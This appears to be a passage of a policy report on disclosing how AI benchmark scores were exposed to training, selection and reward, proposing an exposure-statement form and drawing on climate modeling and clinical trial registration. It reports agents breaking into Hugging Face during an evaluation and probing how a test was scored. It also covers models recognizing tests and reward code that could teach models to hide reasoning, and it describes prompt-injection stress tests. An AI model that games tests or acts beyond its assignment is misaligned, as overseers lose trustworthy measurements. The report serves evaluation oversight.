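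OpenAI built the third test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The company took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second, easier target in the surrounding computer system. A model could get the answer by attacking that target, but doing so was outside its assignment. OpenAI's launch post advertised the result as a drop from 48 percent to zero. The system card gives 55.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort.

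OpenAI's statement about this test is close to what a reader needs. OpenAI says that it didn't train Astra specifically for the test, but that the reward penalized the same general kind of misbehavior elsewhere. The score of zero is therefore evidence that the training carried over to an unfamiliar case, though OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services and can't show how Astra would behave everywhere.

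A model can also recognize a new test as a test. OpenAI searched Astra's written reasoning for passages about how it would be graded or monitored, and writes that readers can treat evaluations with such reasoning much like contaminated ones. It found significantly more of this reasoning in the planted-target test than in simulated everyday work. Most of it was about whether the assigned problem was impossible on purpose, which is less worrying than recognizing the planted target as a trap. Still, keeping a test out of training does not guarantee that the model will behave as it would outside a test.

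These disclosures include less information about selection. OpenAI sensibly required Astra models to pass certain alignment evaluations before wider use inside the company. But if a published test was also one of these required evaluations, its score has selection exposure, because a version that failed would have gone back for more work. Readers would need to know which tests the models had to pass and how many versions failed them.

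### Practicing with the examiner

Of the five tests, OpenAI's test of hidden instructions is the closest to Astra's training. An attacker can place commands in a web page or email to make an AI agent leak data or spend money. OpenAI trained Astra to resist such commands using GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also measured its resistance with automated GPT-Red evaluations. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of the attacks in those evaluations.

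The system card also includes a 1,810-attack test by an outside company, Gray Swan. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5 percent of scenarios, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Dividing 8.5 by 15 gives a success rate of at least 0.57 percent per attempt, nearly three times the 0.21 percent on OpenAI's own test. The gap might exist because Astra had trained against GPT-Red, or because Gray Swan collected harder attacks. Astra improved greatly on both tests, so its new resistance extended beyond the attacker it had trained against.

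OpenAI states that the attackers in its multi-turn jailbreak tests, which adapt to the model's replies, were held out of training and were quite different from those used in training. A similar statement about GPT-Red would make the 99.79 percent easier to interpret.

Some comparisons have a different problem. OpenAI used the failures of older models to choose the test questions. It built one set of safety tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and its factuality test uses conversations in which users had reported errors by earlier models. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on a random 10 percent of requests. On a test made entirely of the old model's failures, the old model would score near zero and the new one 90 percent, although they are equally good. Real models share many weaknesses, so the distortion would usually be smaller. OpenAI warns that error rates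 on these tests don't represent normal use, and says it expected earlier models to do badly on the jailbreak prompts.

OpenAI published the card on September 3 and clarified on September 9 which alignment tests it had built after training. It deserves credit for adding this and dating the change. But anyone who relied on the card before the clarification knew less about the tests behind OpenAI's claim that Astra was better aligned.

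### Anthropic and the Allen Institute

Anthropic, which scored 0 in the 2024 review, has since published more about contamination. *Benchmark Contamination*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic removes benchmark material from its training data, including copies of images, but considers some leakage inevitable. For SWE-bench, the company had a Claude model compare each of the tested model's fixes with the official one and rate how likely the tested model was to have memorized it. This comparison helps show whether the model used what it had seen, which a text search does not. It is less reliable for short fixes, since two good programmers may independently write the same line.

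Much else remains private. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the later Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists their training data and methods as undisclosed. Lack of space is unlikely to be the reason, since the system card for the two models has 319 pages, according to the personal wiki page *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*. The same page reports that Anthropic averaged its benchmark results over five trials at maximum effort. Averaging prevents the company from publishing a single lucky run, but it doesn't correct for luck in choosing the checkpoint.

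Most of those scores belong to Mythos 5, which Anthropic initially offered only to selected partners. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards and scored slightly lower where they intervened. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organizations that could not fully evaluate even the public version because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. On one programming benchmark, this happened with every prompt. When outsiders cannot run a test properly, the developer's own account of the score matters more.

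Anthropic also volunteered that a technical error gave its reward code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. Developers often read this reasoning to check for bad intentions, and they try to keep it out of the reward because a model rewarded for harmless-looking thoughts may learn to hide the others. Any safety result based on reading Mythos Preview's reasoning therefore relies on something that was partly exposed to the reward. Outsiders could not have found this error, and the disclosure shows that a company can trace such a problem and estimate its size. OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of Astra's reasoning.

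The Allen Institute took a different approach with Olmo 3 by publishing the training data, which is how outsiders found the leaked ZebraLogic puzzles.

| Developer and models | Training exposure | Selection exposure | Reward exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Identifies some safety tests built after training | Says that scores vary by checkpoint, set-up and run | Describes penalties for cheating on other tasks, and is fairly confident that it did not significantly grade the reasoning |
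| Anthropic, Claude Mythos models | Filters out benchmarks, expects some leaks, and checks SWE-bench answers for memorization | Averages five runs for Mythos 5 | Reported that the reward code had seen some of Mythos Preview's reasoning |
| Allen Institute, Olmo 3 | Released the data | Labels one long-document benchmark as used in development and another as held out | Released the data, which let outsiders find leaked puzzles |

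The disclosures in this table cover particular tests or mistakes. None of the three developers describes every kind of exposure for every score it cites, so a reader cannot assume that a score without a warning is free of exposure.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed documentation rules. Since August 2025, developers placing new general-purpose models on the EU market have had to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested them, including the results. The documentation must describe the data used for training, testing and validation, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Developers of the most capable models must also describe their evaluation methods in detail. A regulator with this documentation might be able to work out part of a benchmark's exposure.

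The public would not see most of this documentation. Developers provide it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities when asked. Developers must publish a summary of the training content, but the official template organizes it by broad source, such as public datasets and websites. That is too coarse to show whether a particular test question was in the data.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter commits developers of the most capable models to evaluate severe risks rigorously. Rigor includes internal validity, which means that a result should not be an artifact of the method. An evaluation distorted by leaked questions would not meet that standard. But the code does not require an exposure record for each score, and its safety chapter does not cover most of the mathematics and programming results in a launch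 post.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A developer that called a safety test independent after training a model on it might break that rule, but the law does not require developers to disclose that a model was exposed to a test. These duties do not cover scores on FrontierMath or SWE-bench unless the developer uses them to assess catastrophic risk.

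New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep enough detail about their safety tests for others to replicate the procedure. That would help with the missing settings that Reuel and colleagues found, but not with exposure, because if a model was trained on the test questions, anyone who repeats the test exactly will get the same inflated score.

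## What an exposure statement for an AI score would contain

Hourdin and colleagues asked each climate center for one document about a model's tuning. An AI developer would need a separate record for each score it cites, because it may train for one benchmark, choose checkpoints with another and not use a third during development. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) offers a form with 27 questions about a benchmark, such as who made it and how it works. That form describes the benchmark, so it can't show how a particular developer used it.

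An exposure statement would record how much a cited metric was used in training, selection and reward. The hypothetical version below has eight fields, some of which appear in published proposals. Those marked "illustrative" are invented, based on the climate recommendations and the kinds of exposure described earlier.

| Field | What the developer enters | Nearest climate practice | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
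| Metric | Benchmark version, number of items, set-up, number of runs, exact model tested | Naming the observations | Published |
| Training | Test items in the training data, related practice material, and how the developer searched | Tuning a single formula to detailed data | Published |
| Selection | Number of candidates, how alike they were, number of rounds | Choosing among versions or runs | Partly published |
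| Reward | Whether the benchmark, its grader or an imitation supplied the reward | Tuning to a target | Illustrative |
| Custody | Who held the test items, and when the developer could see them | None, since observations are usually public | Partly published |
| Earlier models | Whether the developer built previous generations with this benchmark | Choices inherited from older versions | Illustrative |
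| Companion score | Result on a similar test that nobody consulted during development | Independent test | Published |
| Unknowns | What the developer could not find out, and why | Parameters the team struggled with | Illustrative |

### The metric and the training data

The metric field prevents simple misunderstandings. Reuel and colleagues trace the statement that GPT-5 scored 99.4 percent "on MATH" to one firm's results on the advanced part of MATH-500, a much narrower test than "MATH" suggests. McCaslin and colleagues already ask developers who report weapons tests to include most of the details in the metric field.

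Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers report training exposure by publishing an overlap figure for each benchmark and explaining how they calculated it. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a fairly thorough search for overlap in a cybersecurity model's training data. The developers looked for exact copies of test questions, then for questions that shared more than half their text with a training passage, and finally for passages with a similar meaning. They reported percentages for each pairing of benchmark and dataset. The search may still have missed some paraphrases, but readers know which kinds of copy it could find.

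An exposure statement would report how much material like the test a model had seen, not just whether it had seen any. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) distinguished strong contamination, where a model has seen a lot of such material, from weak contamination, where it has seen only a little. It counted such exposure as contamination even if the developer had intended it.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports a case that neither answer would fit. Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, was poor at mathematics after pretraining. The team used 200 of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, to develop better training data, and reported its final score only on the other 1,119. The new data also included GSM8K's official practice problems. An accurate entry would therefore record that the team consulted 200 test problems and kept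 1,119 aside, but trained the model on problems of the same kind. It would also mention that mathematics had needed special effort, much as Hourdin and colleagues wanted centers to mention parameters they had struggled with.

### Counting the candidates

The number of candidates is a poor guide to selection exposure unless readers also know how similar the candidates were. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how large a lead over a rival must be before chance and selection are unlikely to explain it. For 27 private variants, the number that Singh and colleagues counted for Meta, the required lead was the same as for 5 to 19 unrelated variants, depending on how strongly the 27 variants' scores were correlated.

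A developer should measure that likeness on the score it cites. For one family of five Qwen variants, Yang and Chen found a typical correlation of about 0.90 when they pooled the questions from two benchmarks, but 0.46 when they averaged the two benchmark scores. The smaller benchmark had less than 9 percent of the questions but accounted for about 91 percent of the chance variation in that average, and the variants agreed much less on it. The second correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of single questions, so the developer should also state its resampling method.

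Often these disclosures will not change the conclusion. Yang and Chen examined 394 gaps between neighboring models on a public leaderboard, and 391 were too small to rule out chance, even assuming no selection.

Their method also assumes a fixed list of candidates. It doesn't cover repeated rounds of testing and changing the model, so the selection field also includes the number of rounds.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) contains a good example of disclosure. The researchers compared eight checkpoints in each of seven experiments. They chose the best checkpoint on half of their 100 prompts, scored it on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits. The checkpoint they had reported was the one chosen most often in six of the experiments, and they explained why they had reported a different one in the seventh.

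Developers also shape models with benchmarks they never formally use. An engineer who has read hundreds of SWE-bench tasks may choose training data with them in mind, just as climate modelers can steer their models toward warming they already know about. Intentions usually go unrecorded, so no form can fully capture this influence, but a developer can use access records to report who saw which scores. Walsh and colleagues encourage developers to state which tasks they monitor during development. A strict rule would count a benchmark as never consulted only if nobody building the model saw its score before the weights were final.

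### Reward, custody and earlier models

None of the reporting standards in the previous section has a field for what a model was rewarded for in training. The hard part of filling in such a field would be deciding which training tasks imitate a benchmark. A developer could list and count the reward tasks that share the benchmark's format and pass rule, and say whether anyone wrote them with the benchmark in mind. For a safety test, the developer would also report any penalties for similar behavior elsewhere in training, as OpenAI did for its planted-target test.

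The custody field draws on the checklist from Reuel and colleagues, which covers how evaluators protect, refresh and give access to held-out items. The field adds the date when the developer could first see those items, since testing an earlier model can reveal even a private benchmark's questions. Secrecy also makes a benchmark harder to trust because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, everyone depends on one organization's judgment that a private test is sound unless a trustworthy third party can see it.

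A team that holds a test out of development can still be exposed to it through earlier generations of its models. The Olmo team held MMLU-Pro out of development for Olmo 2 and, as Ettinger and colleagues report, again for Olmo 3. But it had published Olmo 2's score in the meantime, so it knew how its earlier methods had performed on the test. This exposure is slight, but a company that has published scores on the same benchmark for five generations has had many more chances to learn from it.

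### Tests nobody consulted

Walsh and colleagues argue that it should be standard practice to keep some tests unseen and declare which ones. For Olmo 3's base models, the team set aside four benchmarks, each matching a broad ability it was trying to develop. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an earlier post-training recipe, compared its development tests with unseen ones and concluded that there was some overfitting to the MATH benchmark, which MATH scores alone could not have revealed.

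Some entries will have to be "unknown", and a developer could use that word to avoid embarrassing answers. The form could require any developer who writes it to state what they searched, what stopped them from finding out, and who might know. A useful entry would be "The supplier has not told us where its tasks came from, and we have asked for an answer by March." Readers could treat an "unknown" with no explanation as exposure.

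### Three levels of tuning

Hourdin and colleagues distinguished between tuning a single formula, tuning a component and tuning the whole climate model. An exposure statement could similarly record whether a developer used a benchmark to choose data, to guide a training stage or to assemble the finished system.

Choosing data has the closest parallel in climate modeling, where scientists tune a single formula before it goes into the global model. The Olmo 2 team tested individual data sources in short training runs before deciding on the full mix. For Olmo 3, the team used one suite of tests for low-compute experiments with small models and another for decisions about the final run. The similarity ends there, because a cloud parameter belongs to a particular formula. A data source can affect weights throughout the network, so nobody can identify the part of the model that a benchmark shaped.

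Training stages correspond even more loosely to the components of a climate model. A modeler can run an atmosphere without an ocean by imposing sea temperatures, but post-training requires a base model. Each stage changes the same weights and carries over the exposure of the stages before it. A company that builds on another developer's base model would therefore need that developer's exposure statement to complete its own.

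The whole system is the finished model with its memory, tools and safeguards. A developer can raise the system's score without changing the model's weights. OpenAI's memory settings, for example, raised a score on ARC-AGI-3. A climate center usually has to adjust parameters again after connecting its model's components.

Hourdin and colleagues also wanted centers to report conflicts between levels, which occur in language models too. For reasoning and coding, the *Tulu 3* team got its best development scores after the first stage of post-training. Later stages still improved results on harder, unseen tests, so a team that trusted the development scores would have stopped too early.

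### Twin models

Hourdin and colleagues proposed twin climate models that would differ only in tuning, and AI models could be paired in the same way to isolate the effect of exposure to test questions. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs for *Hubble*. One model in each pair learned from ordinary web text, and the other from nearly the same text with test questions and other passages inserted. They randomly chose how often each item appeared, from zero to 256 times, so they could attribute differences in memorization to the repetitions. The insertions made up less than 0.1 percent of the training text and did not harm the models' general abilities.

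The results agree with the pretraining experiments described earlier, since memorization grew with repetition and faded when passages appeared only early in training. But the largest Hubble models had 8 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens, so the exact numbers may not apply to frontier models.

*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes the reverse experiment. The researchers searched the training data for questions from two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, removed the copies they could detect, and retrained a model with 7 billion weights. Its scores did not fall, so those copies probably explained little of its performance. Paraphrases the search missed would have remained in both versions of the data, so the comparison does not measure their effect.

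These twins show how much exposure raised a score, whereas the climate twins were meant to show how much projections depend on tuning. To get closer to the climate idea, a developer could take two candidates with equal scores on the cited benchmark and run both on an independent test. A large difference would mean that the cited score is weak evidence of the broader ability. This comparison would cost little because the developer has already trained both candidates. Retraining a frontier model from scratch would be expensive, but a developer could copy the model before its last training stage and run that stage without the tasks that resemble the benchmark.

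### One model with three scores

Suppose a company called Corvane releases a model, Corvane 4, and cites its scores on three benchmarks. Fixit has bug-fixing tasks from public code, Clauses has questions about contracts, and Bookkeep has accounting tasks. All the names and numbers are invented.

| Field | Fixit: 88% | Clauses: 81% | Bookkeep: 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Version 2, 500 tasks, one run | Version 1, 1,000 questions, one run | Version 1, 400 tasks, one run |
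| Training | Text search found 3% of tasks; 30,000 similar practice tasks | Staff studied errors on 200 randomly chosen questions and added training text | None; the authors wrote the tasks after training ended, and Corvane made no accounting exercises |
| Selection | 20 checkpoints, one round; no pair differed on more than 40 tasks | Six data mixes, three rounds, on the same 200 questions | None |
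| Reward | Yes, from the 30,000 practice tasks, which have similar hidden tests | No | No |
| Custody | Public | Public | An outside institute, which ran the test on its own computers |
| Earlier models | Corvane 2 and 3 | None | None |
| Companion score | 71% on 400 tasks written after training ended | 79% on the other 800 questions | Not needed |
| Unknowns | Whether the supplier based its practice tasks on Fixit; answer due in March | How much the added text helped on the other 800 | None known |

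Fixit was a target, Clauses is partly exposed, and Bookkeep is an independent test.

A buyer who wants the model to fix bugs in private code should start from 71 percent. If a competitor advertises 90 percent on Fixit without a statement, the buyer can't tell which model is better and should ask for the competitor's result on the newer tasks. On contracts, 79 percent is a fairer figure than 81, but it may still be too high, because in the MuSR experiment described earlier, practicing on half a benchmark raised scores on the other half just as much. The 64 percent on Bookkeep is the lowest of the three scores but needs no correction for exposure. With 400 tasks, it has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

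A regulator would also consider which kind of error does more harm. If it fears that a model good at repairing code could help attackers find flaws, the inflated 88 percent is the cautious figure. If a public agency plans to let the model maintain a hospital's software, overstating the model's ability is dangerous and the regulator should use 71 percent. In both cases, until the answer arrives, it could assume that the supplier copied Fixit.

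The 17-point gap between Fixit and the newer tasks may come partly from exposure and partly from the newer tasks being harder. Choosing among those 20 checkpoints would add at most about 1.7 points on average, by the calculation in the section on selection. To estimate the effect of difficulty, a researcher could run an open model that never practiced for Fixit on both sets. If it scored 60 percent on Fixit and 50 percent on the newer tasks, difficulty might explain about 10 of the 17 points, leaving 7 for practice, reward and selection. This estimate is rough because the newer tasks may not be harder by the same amount for both models.

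The Clauses entry allows a better measurement. Corvane 4 scored 81 percent overall and 79 percent on the 800 questions its developers had not studied, so it scored 89 percent on the 200 they had. Chance is unlikely to explain a 10-point gap between groups of that size. Corvane chose the 200 at random, so they were probably not much easier than the rest. If its staff had picked them by hand, the researcher could not have separated the effect of practice from the difficulty of the questions.

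### Making the form short enough to fill in

Eight fields for each of 40 benchmarks would make 320 entries, and many would probably stay blank. When Reuel and colleagues checked 635 benchmarks, two of the fields in their records were empty for every benchmark: a link to a plan registered in advance, and whether the benchmark or model was still maintained. They accept partly filled records and show readers what is missing. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes a checklist for reporting how researchers configured the AI models they tested, and suggests that journals could require just a short core of it at submission.

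A short exposure statement could fit on one line per score. It would give "yes", "partly", "no" or "unknown" for training, selection and reward, followed by the companion score. The line for Fixit would be "yes, yes, yes; 71% on new tasks", and the line for Clauses would be "partly, partly, no; 79% on the other 800 questions". The developer would complete all eight fields only for scores that it advertises prominently or uses to support a safety claim. A buyer could read the line and a researcher could open the details, since Reuel and colleagues already present the same record in both a plain summary and a technical view.

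Software could fill in part of the form. The program that runs a benchmark can log each model it tests, the date and the answers, which is enough to count the candidates and measure how alike they were. The reward field would take more work, because someone who knows the benchmark would have to decide which practice tasks resemble it.

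## Whether disclosure could be required and checked

The invented company Corvane admitted its exposure to Fixit and published a companion score 17 points below the one it would prefer to advertise. A real company would probably lose sales if it did this and its competitors didn't. Climate centers began recording their tuning without a law requiring it, but they had less to lose than a company would.

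### Public centers and competing companies

Most climate centers are government laboratories or publicly funded institutes that share their output through CMIP, and a center does not lose customers because its model simulates rainfall slightly worse than another's. Reputation and funding still matter, and the Met Office sells forecasts. But even though a center loses little by admitting that it tuned its model to the observed warming, the tuning record has gaps.

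AI developers use scores to compete for customers, so a developer that admits exposure makes its score look worse than that of a rival that did the same thing and kept quiet. A rule that binds every developer would remove this disadvantage, which strengthens the case for requiring disclosure. Readers also have more need of a score's history when its publisher profits from a high number.

There is a respectable argument that disclosure need not be required, but it holds only if buyers notice silence and sellers can't lie. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how sellers can be led to disclose voluntarily. The seller with the best news discloses it, so buyers think less of everyone who stays quiet. The seller with the next-best news then has a reason to speak, and so on down to the worst. In the 2024 review, however, 21 of 30 developers had not adequately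 reported train-test overlap, and many of them went on selling their models without obvious harm.

Developers also guard their training data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes training information as commercially sensitive. Without that information, outsiders can check only indirectly, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a developer could defeat indirect checks by training its model not to reveal its data. They also mention accusations that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated on ARC-AGI. OpenAI denied this, but outsiders could not settle the matter. An honest developer in that position would benefit from a check that people trust. Secrecy therefore strengthens the case for requiring disclosure. But a full list of data sources and reward tasks would help competitors, which is a reason not to publish everything.

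### What a reader can do with a tuning note

A climate modeler who reports changing the fall speed of ice tells other scientists which clouds to examine. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this component-level understanding, the ability to trace a model's success or failure to a particular part. It contrasts this with knowing that a model passed a test or which inputs affect its output.

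Their examples include CESM2, an American climate model whose climate sensitivity was too high. The standard CMIP simulations had not revealed the fault, which researchers found when they simulated the last ice age and the model became unstable. The model behaved normally once they restored an older scheme for cloud droplets and ice crystals, and they traced the problem to wrongly specified particle concentrations. A good record of the developers' changes would help anyone repeating that search.

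The parts of a climate model interact, which limits such tracing. O'Loughlin and colleagues use the term "fuzzy modularity" for this interaction and accept that a complete explanation of a property such as climate sensitivity may be impossible.

Neural networks are even harder to explain. The usual methods relate inputs to outputs without showing how the network gets from one to the other, and different methods can give incompatible explanations of the same network. In one survey that O'Loughlin and colleagues cite, 84 percent of the practitioners interviewed had run into such disagreements. In one exception, researchers found groups of neurons that produced trees in an image-generating network, and could add or remove trees by turning those neurons up or down. But nobody has shown in comparable detail how training for SWE-bench changes a frontier model.

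This weakens the case for disclosure somewhat. If a developer says that Fixit supplied the reward, readers know to distrust the Fixit score, but they need a companion score to learn what else the practice changed. The same difficulty also strengthens the case for requiring disclosure, because if nobody can read a model's history from its weights, the developer's records are the main evidence. O'Loughlin and colleagues suggest clear standards for documenting how climate scientists build and train neural networks.

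### Exposure that the developer did not choose

Unlike a climate model, which cannot seek out the satellite record it will be tested against, an AI agent may look for the answers to its evaluation. In 2026, OpenAI agents reached outside their test environment during an evaluation, and the nonprofit evaluator METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

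A developer could truthfully report that it never trained its model on a test, even though the model found the grading rules while taking it. To catch this, someone has to record the model's actions and search them for signs that it opened files or websites outside the task. This is a reason not to rely on the developer's statement alone, and it strengthens the case for requiring developers to keep complete test records and show them to an outsider.

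### When medicine made reporting a duty

Medical researchers used to decide for themselves which trial results to publish. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues checked how 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been reported in journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were presented as positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51 percent. Publishing results for only the best of several private model variants misleads readers in much the same way.

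In 2004, before legislators acted, the editors of a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials listed in a public register, starting with trials that began after July 2005. Deborah Zarin and colleagues found that the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register, grew by 73 percent between May and October 2005.

A 2007 US law went further and required results from many trials to be posted on the register, usually within a year of collecting the main data. It allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day. Monique Anderson and colleagues (2015) checked compliance in the first years of this requirement. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked again after a detailed rule clarifying who must report took effect in January 2017.

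| Study | Trials checked | Reported on time | Reported by the time of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 13,327 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |

The two studies chose their trials differently, so the rule may not have caused all of the improvement. More than a decade after the law passed, most trials still missed the deadline. DeVito and colleagues found no further improvement after July 2018, and the FDA had not yet fined anyone.

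Mild enforcement seems to have worked when the FDA tried it. Before issuing its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, the agency had sent only a few dozen preliminary letters, and most recipients then supplied the missing results. The agency chose whom to write to, so others might not have responded as readily.

The medical evidence also complicates the contrast between public centers and private companies. Goldacre and colleagues (2018) found that companies had reported results for 68 percent of the trials that were due on the European register, which also required results, while universities, hospitals and other noncommercial sponsors had reported 11 percent. A company with a compliance department may meet a reporting requirement more reliably than a public institute that hasn't been told to make it a priority. Large AI developers could probably comply if disclosure were required.

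A fine of $10,000 a day comes to $3.65 million a year, which a leading AI developer would hardly notice, so the size of the penalty would need rethinking. A rule that a developer may not advertise a score until its exposure statement is complete would be harder to ignore. CMIP7 has the same kind of rule, under which a model's data is not published without documentation.

A test of an AI model is also easier to hide than a medical trial. A trial involves patients, doctors and an ethics committee, and once its organizers have registered it, anyone can see whether the results are late. A developer can compare 20 checkpoints overnight without telling anyone outside the company.

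### Who could require it, and when

The US Congress is unlikely to require disclosure soon. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposes federal AI legislation and Congress is at an impasse. Existing US law against deceptive advertising might apply to a developer that falsely called a test independent, but it does not require developers to say anything about exposure.

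California is a more plausible starting point. Its law already requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, so legislators could also require an exposure statement for each test behind those assessments. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, says that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance around the world. In the European Union, the AI Office could ask for the same information in the technical documentation that developers must already keep, though the public would not see it.

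A federal agency would have more technical staff than most states, and the obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's AI testing center. The center is supposed to be independent, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. The federal government also has a framework for examining models for up to 30 days before release, which the White House plans to keep secret, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer about its secretive frontier AI framework*. An agency that worked in secret could collect exposure statements, but readers of the scores would be no better informed.

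Benchmark owners and leaderboards could require disclosure without a law, as the medical journals did. A leaderboard could refuse to list a model without a disclosure statement, and the owner of an unpublished test could require one before granting access. Large customers could write the same requirement into their contracts. None of them could stop a developer from running a freely available benchmark and posting the result on its own website, so a law would still be needed to cover every advertised score.

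The simplest rule would require a developer to publish a statement whenever it cites a score. A threshold could exempt small companies, and California's, set at $500 million in annual revenue, would be a convenient choice. But a developer could avoid the requirement by keeping a score private. That might be tolerable for a mathematics benchmark that others can run, but it would be bad for a safety test, where the result a company prefers to hide may be the most important one.

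For safety tests, the duty should therefore start when the developer runs the test on a model it plans to release. Medical law likewise applies to a trial whether or not the result is favorable. In both cases the developer should update the statement when it revises the score, and should resolve any "unknown" entry within a fixed period, perhaps 90 days.

### What an auditor could learn from the logs

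The form in the previous section contains specific claims, and a large developer's computers keep records relevant to most of them, so an auditor would not have to reconstruct the whole training process. The table uses entries like Corvane's.

| Claim | Relevant records | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer compared 20 checkpoints in one round | Test logs, saved checkpoints, use of chips | Match each test to a saved model, and look for chip time that no log explains |
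| No two checkpoints differed on more than 40 tasks | Stored answers | Recount the differences, then rerun the test on two checkpoints |
| The benchmark supplied no reward | Settings and grading programs for each reinforcement learning run | List every task set and grader, search them for the benchmark, and read a random sample |
| Nobody saw the score before training ended | Access records and file dates | Compare the dates and interview staff |

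Reading a sample would reveal widespread imitation but could miss a little of it. Suppose 300 of Corvane's 30,000 practice tasks, or 1 percent, imitated Fixit. An auditor who read 300 tasks chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, because

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

At ten minutes a task, that would take 50 hours. If only 30 tasks imitated Fixit, the chance would fall to 26 percent. The auditor could improve these odds by using software to find the tasks most like Fixit and reading those first.

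Developers could also make their logs difficult to rewrite unnoticed. Each day, a program would compute a fingerprint of the log, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters an entry, and send it to the auditor. The fingerprint would not reveal the log's contents. If the company later produced an edited log, its fingerprints would not match the ones the auditor had received.

Checking logs doesn't reveal tests that nobody logged. A 500-question multiple-choice test takes so little computing that it might not show up in a large developer's chip records, though long programming tasks show up more clearly. An engineer could also try the questions through an ordinary customer account. Protecting staff from being fired for reporting unlogged tests would usefully supplement the logs.

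Assessing reward exposure takes more judgment than assessing selection exposure, because auditors may disagree about whether a task set imitates the benchmark. Each auditor should publish the rule it used to decide this, so that readers can compare results across companies.

### Keeping trade secrets

Much of an exposure statement would reveal little to a competitor, since a line such as "Partly, yes, no; 71% on new tasks" does not explain how to build a model. The sensitive details are the data sources, the suppliers and the design of the reward, and an auditor can examine those on the company's computers without taking copies. If the exact number of candidates is sensitive, the public statement could give a range, such as 10 to 30.

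McCaslin and colleagues' arrangement for withheld details is meant to keep dangerous biological information from the public, but it would also work for commercial secrets. Anthropic already intends to give outside evaluators deep access to its private information and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The US trial law lets companies delay reporting certain results while they seek approval for a product. A similar delay for sensitive parts of an exposure statement would be reasonable if the short public line were published immediately.

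Secrecy is a weaker excuse for refusing to answer "yes" or "no", because a company that cites a benchmark to attract customers has already made its performance on that benchmark public.

### The audits promised in 2026

Six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, though not to check advertised scores. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

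- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent board committee that oversees the process

In December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They set no date by which the auditors must finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The accord has no announced enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding".

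None of the four layers specifically covers published benchmark scores. An auditor might still examine some of them, because a company needs tests to monitor what its model can do, and a test whose answers have leaked into training is a faulty control. On that reading, the audit would check for leaked answers in tests of hacking or biological risk, but not in most of the mathematics and programming tests whose scores appear in a launch announcement.

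The companies are largely free to choose a narrower reading. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Customers might also mistake a favorable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points out. If a report left out exposure, buyers could easily think someone had checked the scores.

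Shortly before the accord, more than 100 researchers and organization leaders proposed firmer terms in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked companies to let independent evaluators examine training practices as well as finished models. The evaluators would control what they publish and accept no payment that depended on their findings. An auditor would need access to training practices to check reward exposure.

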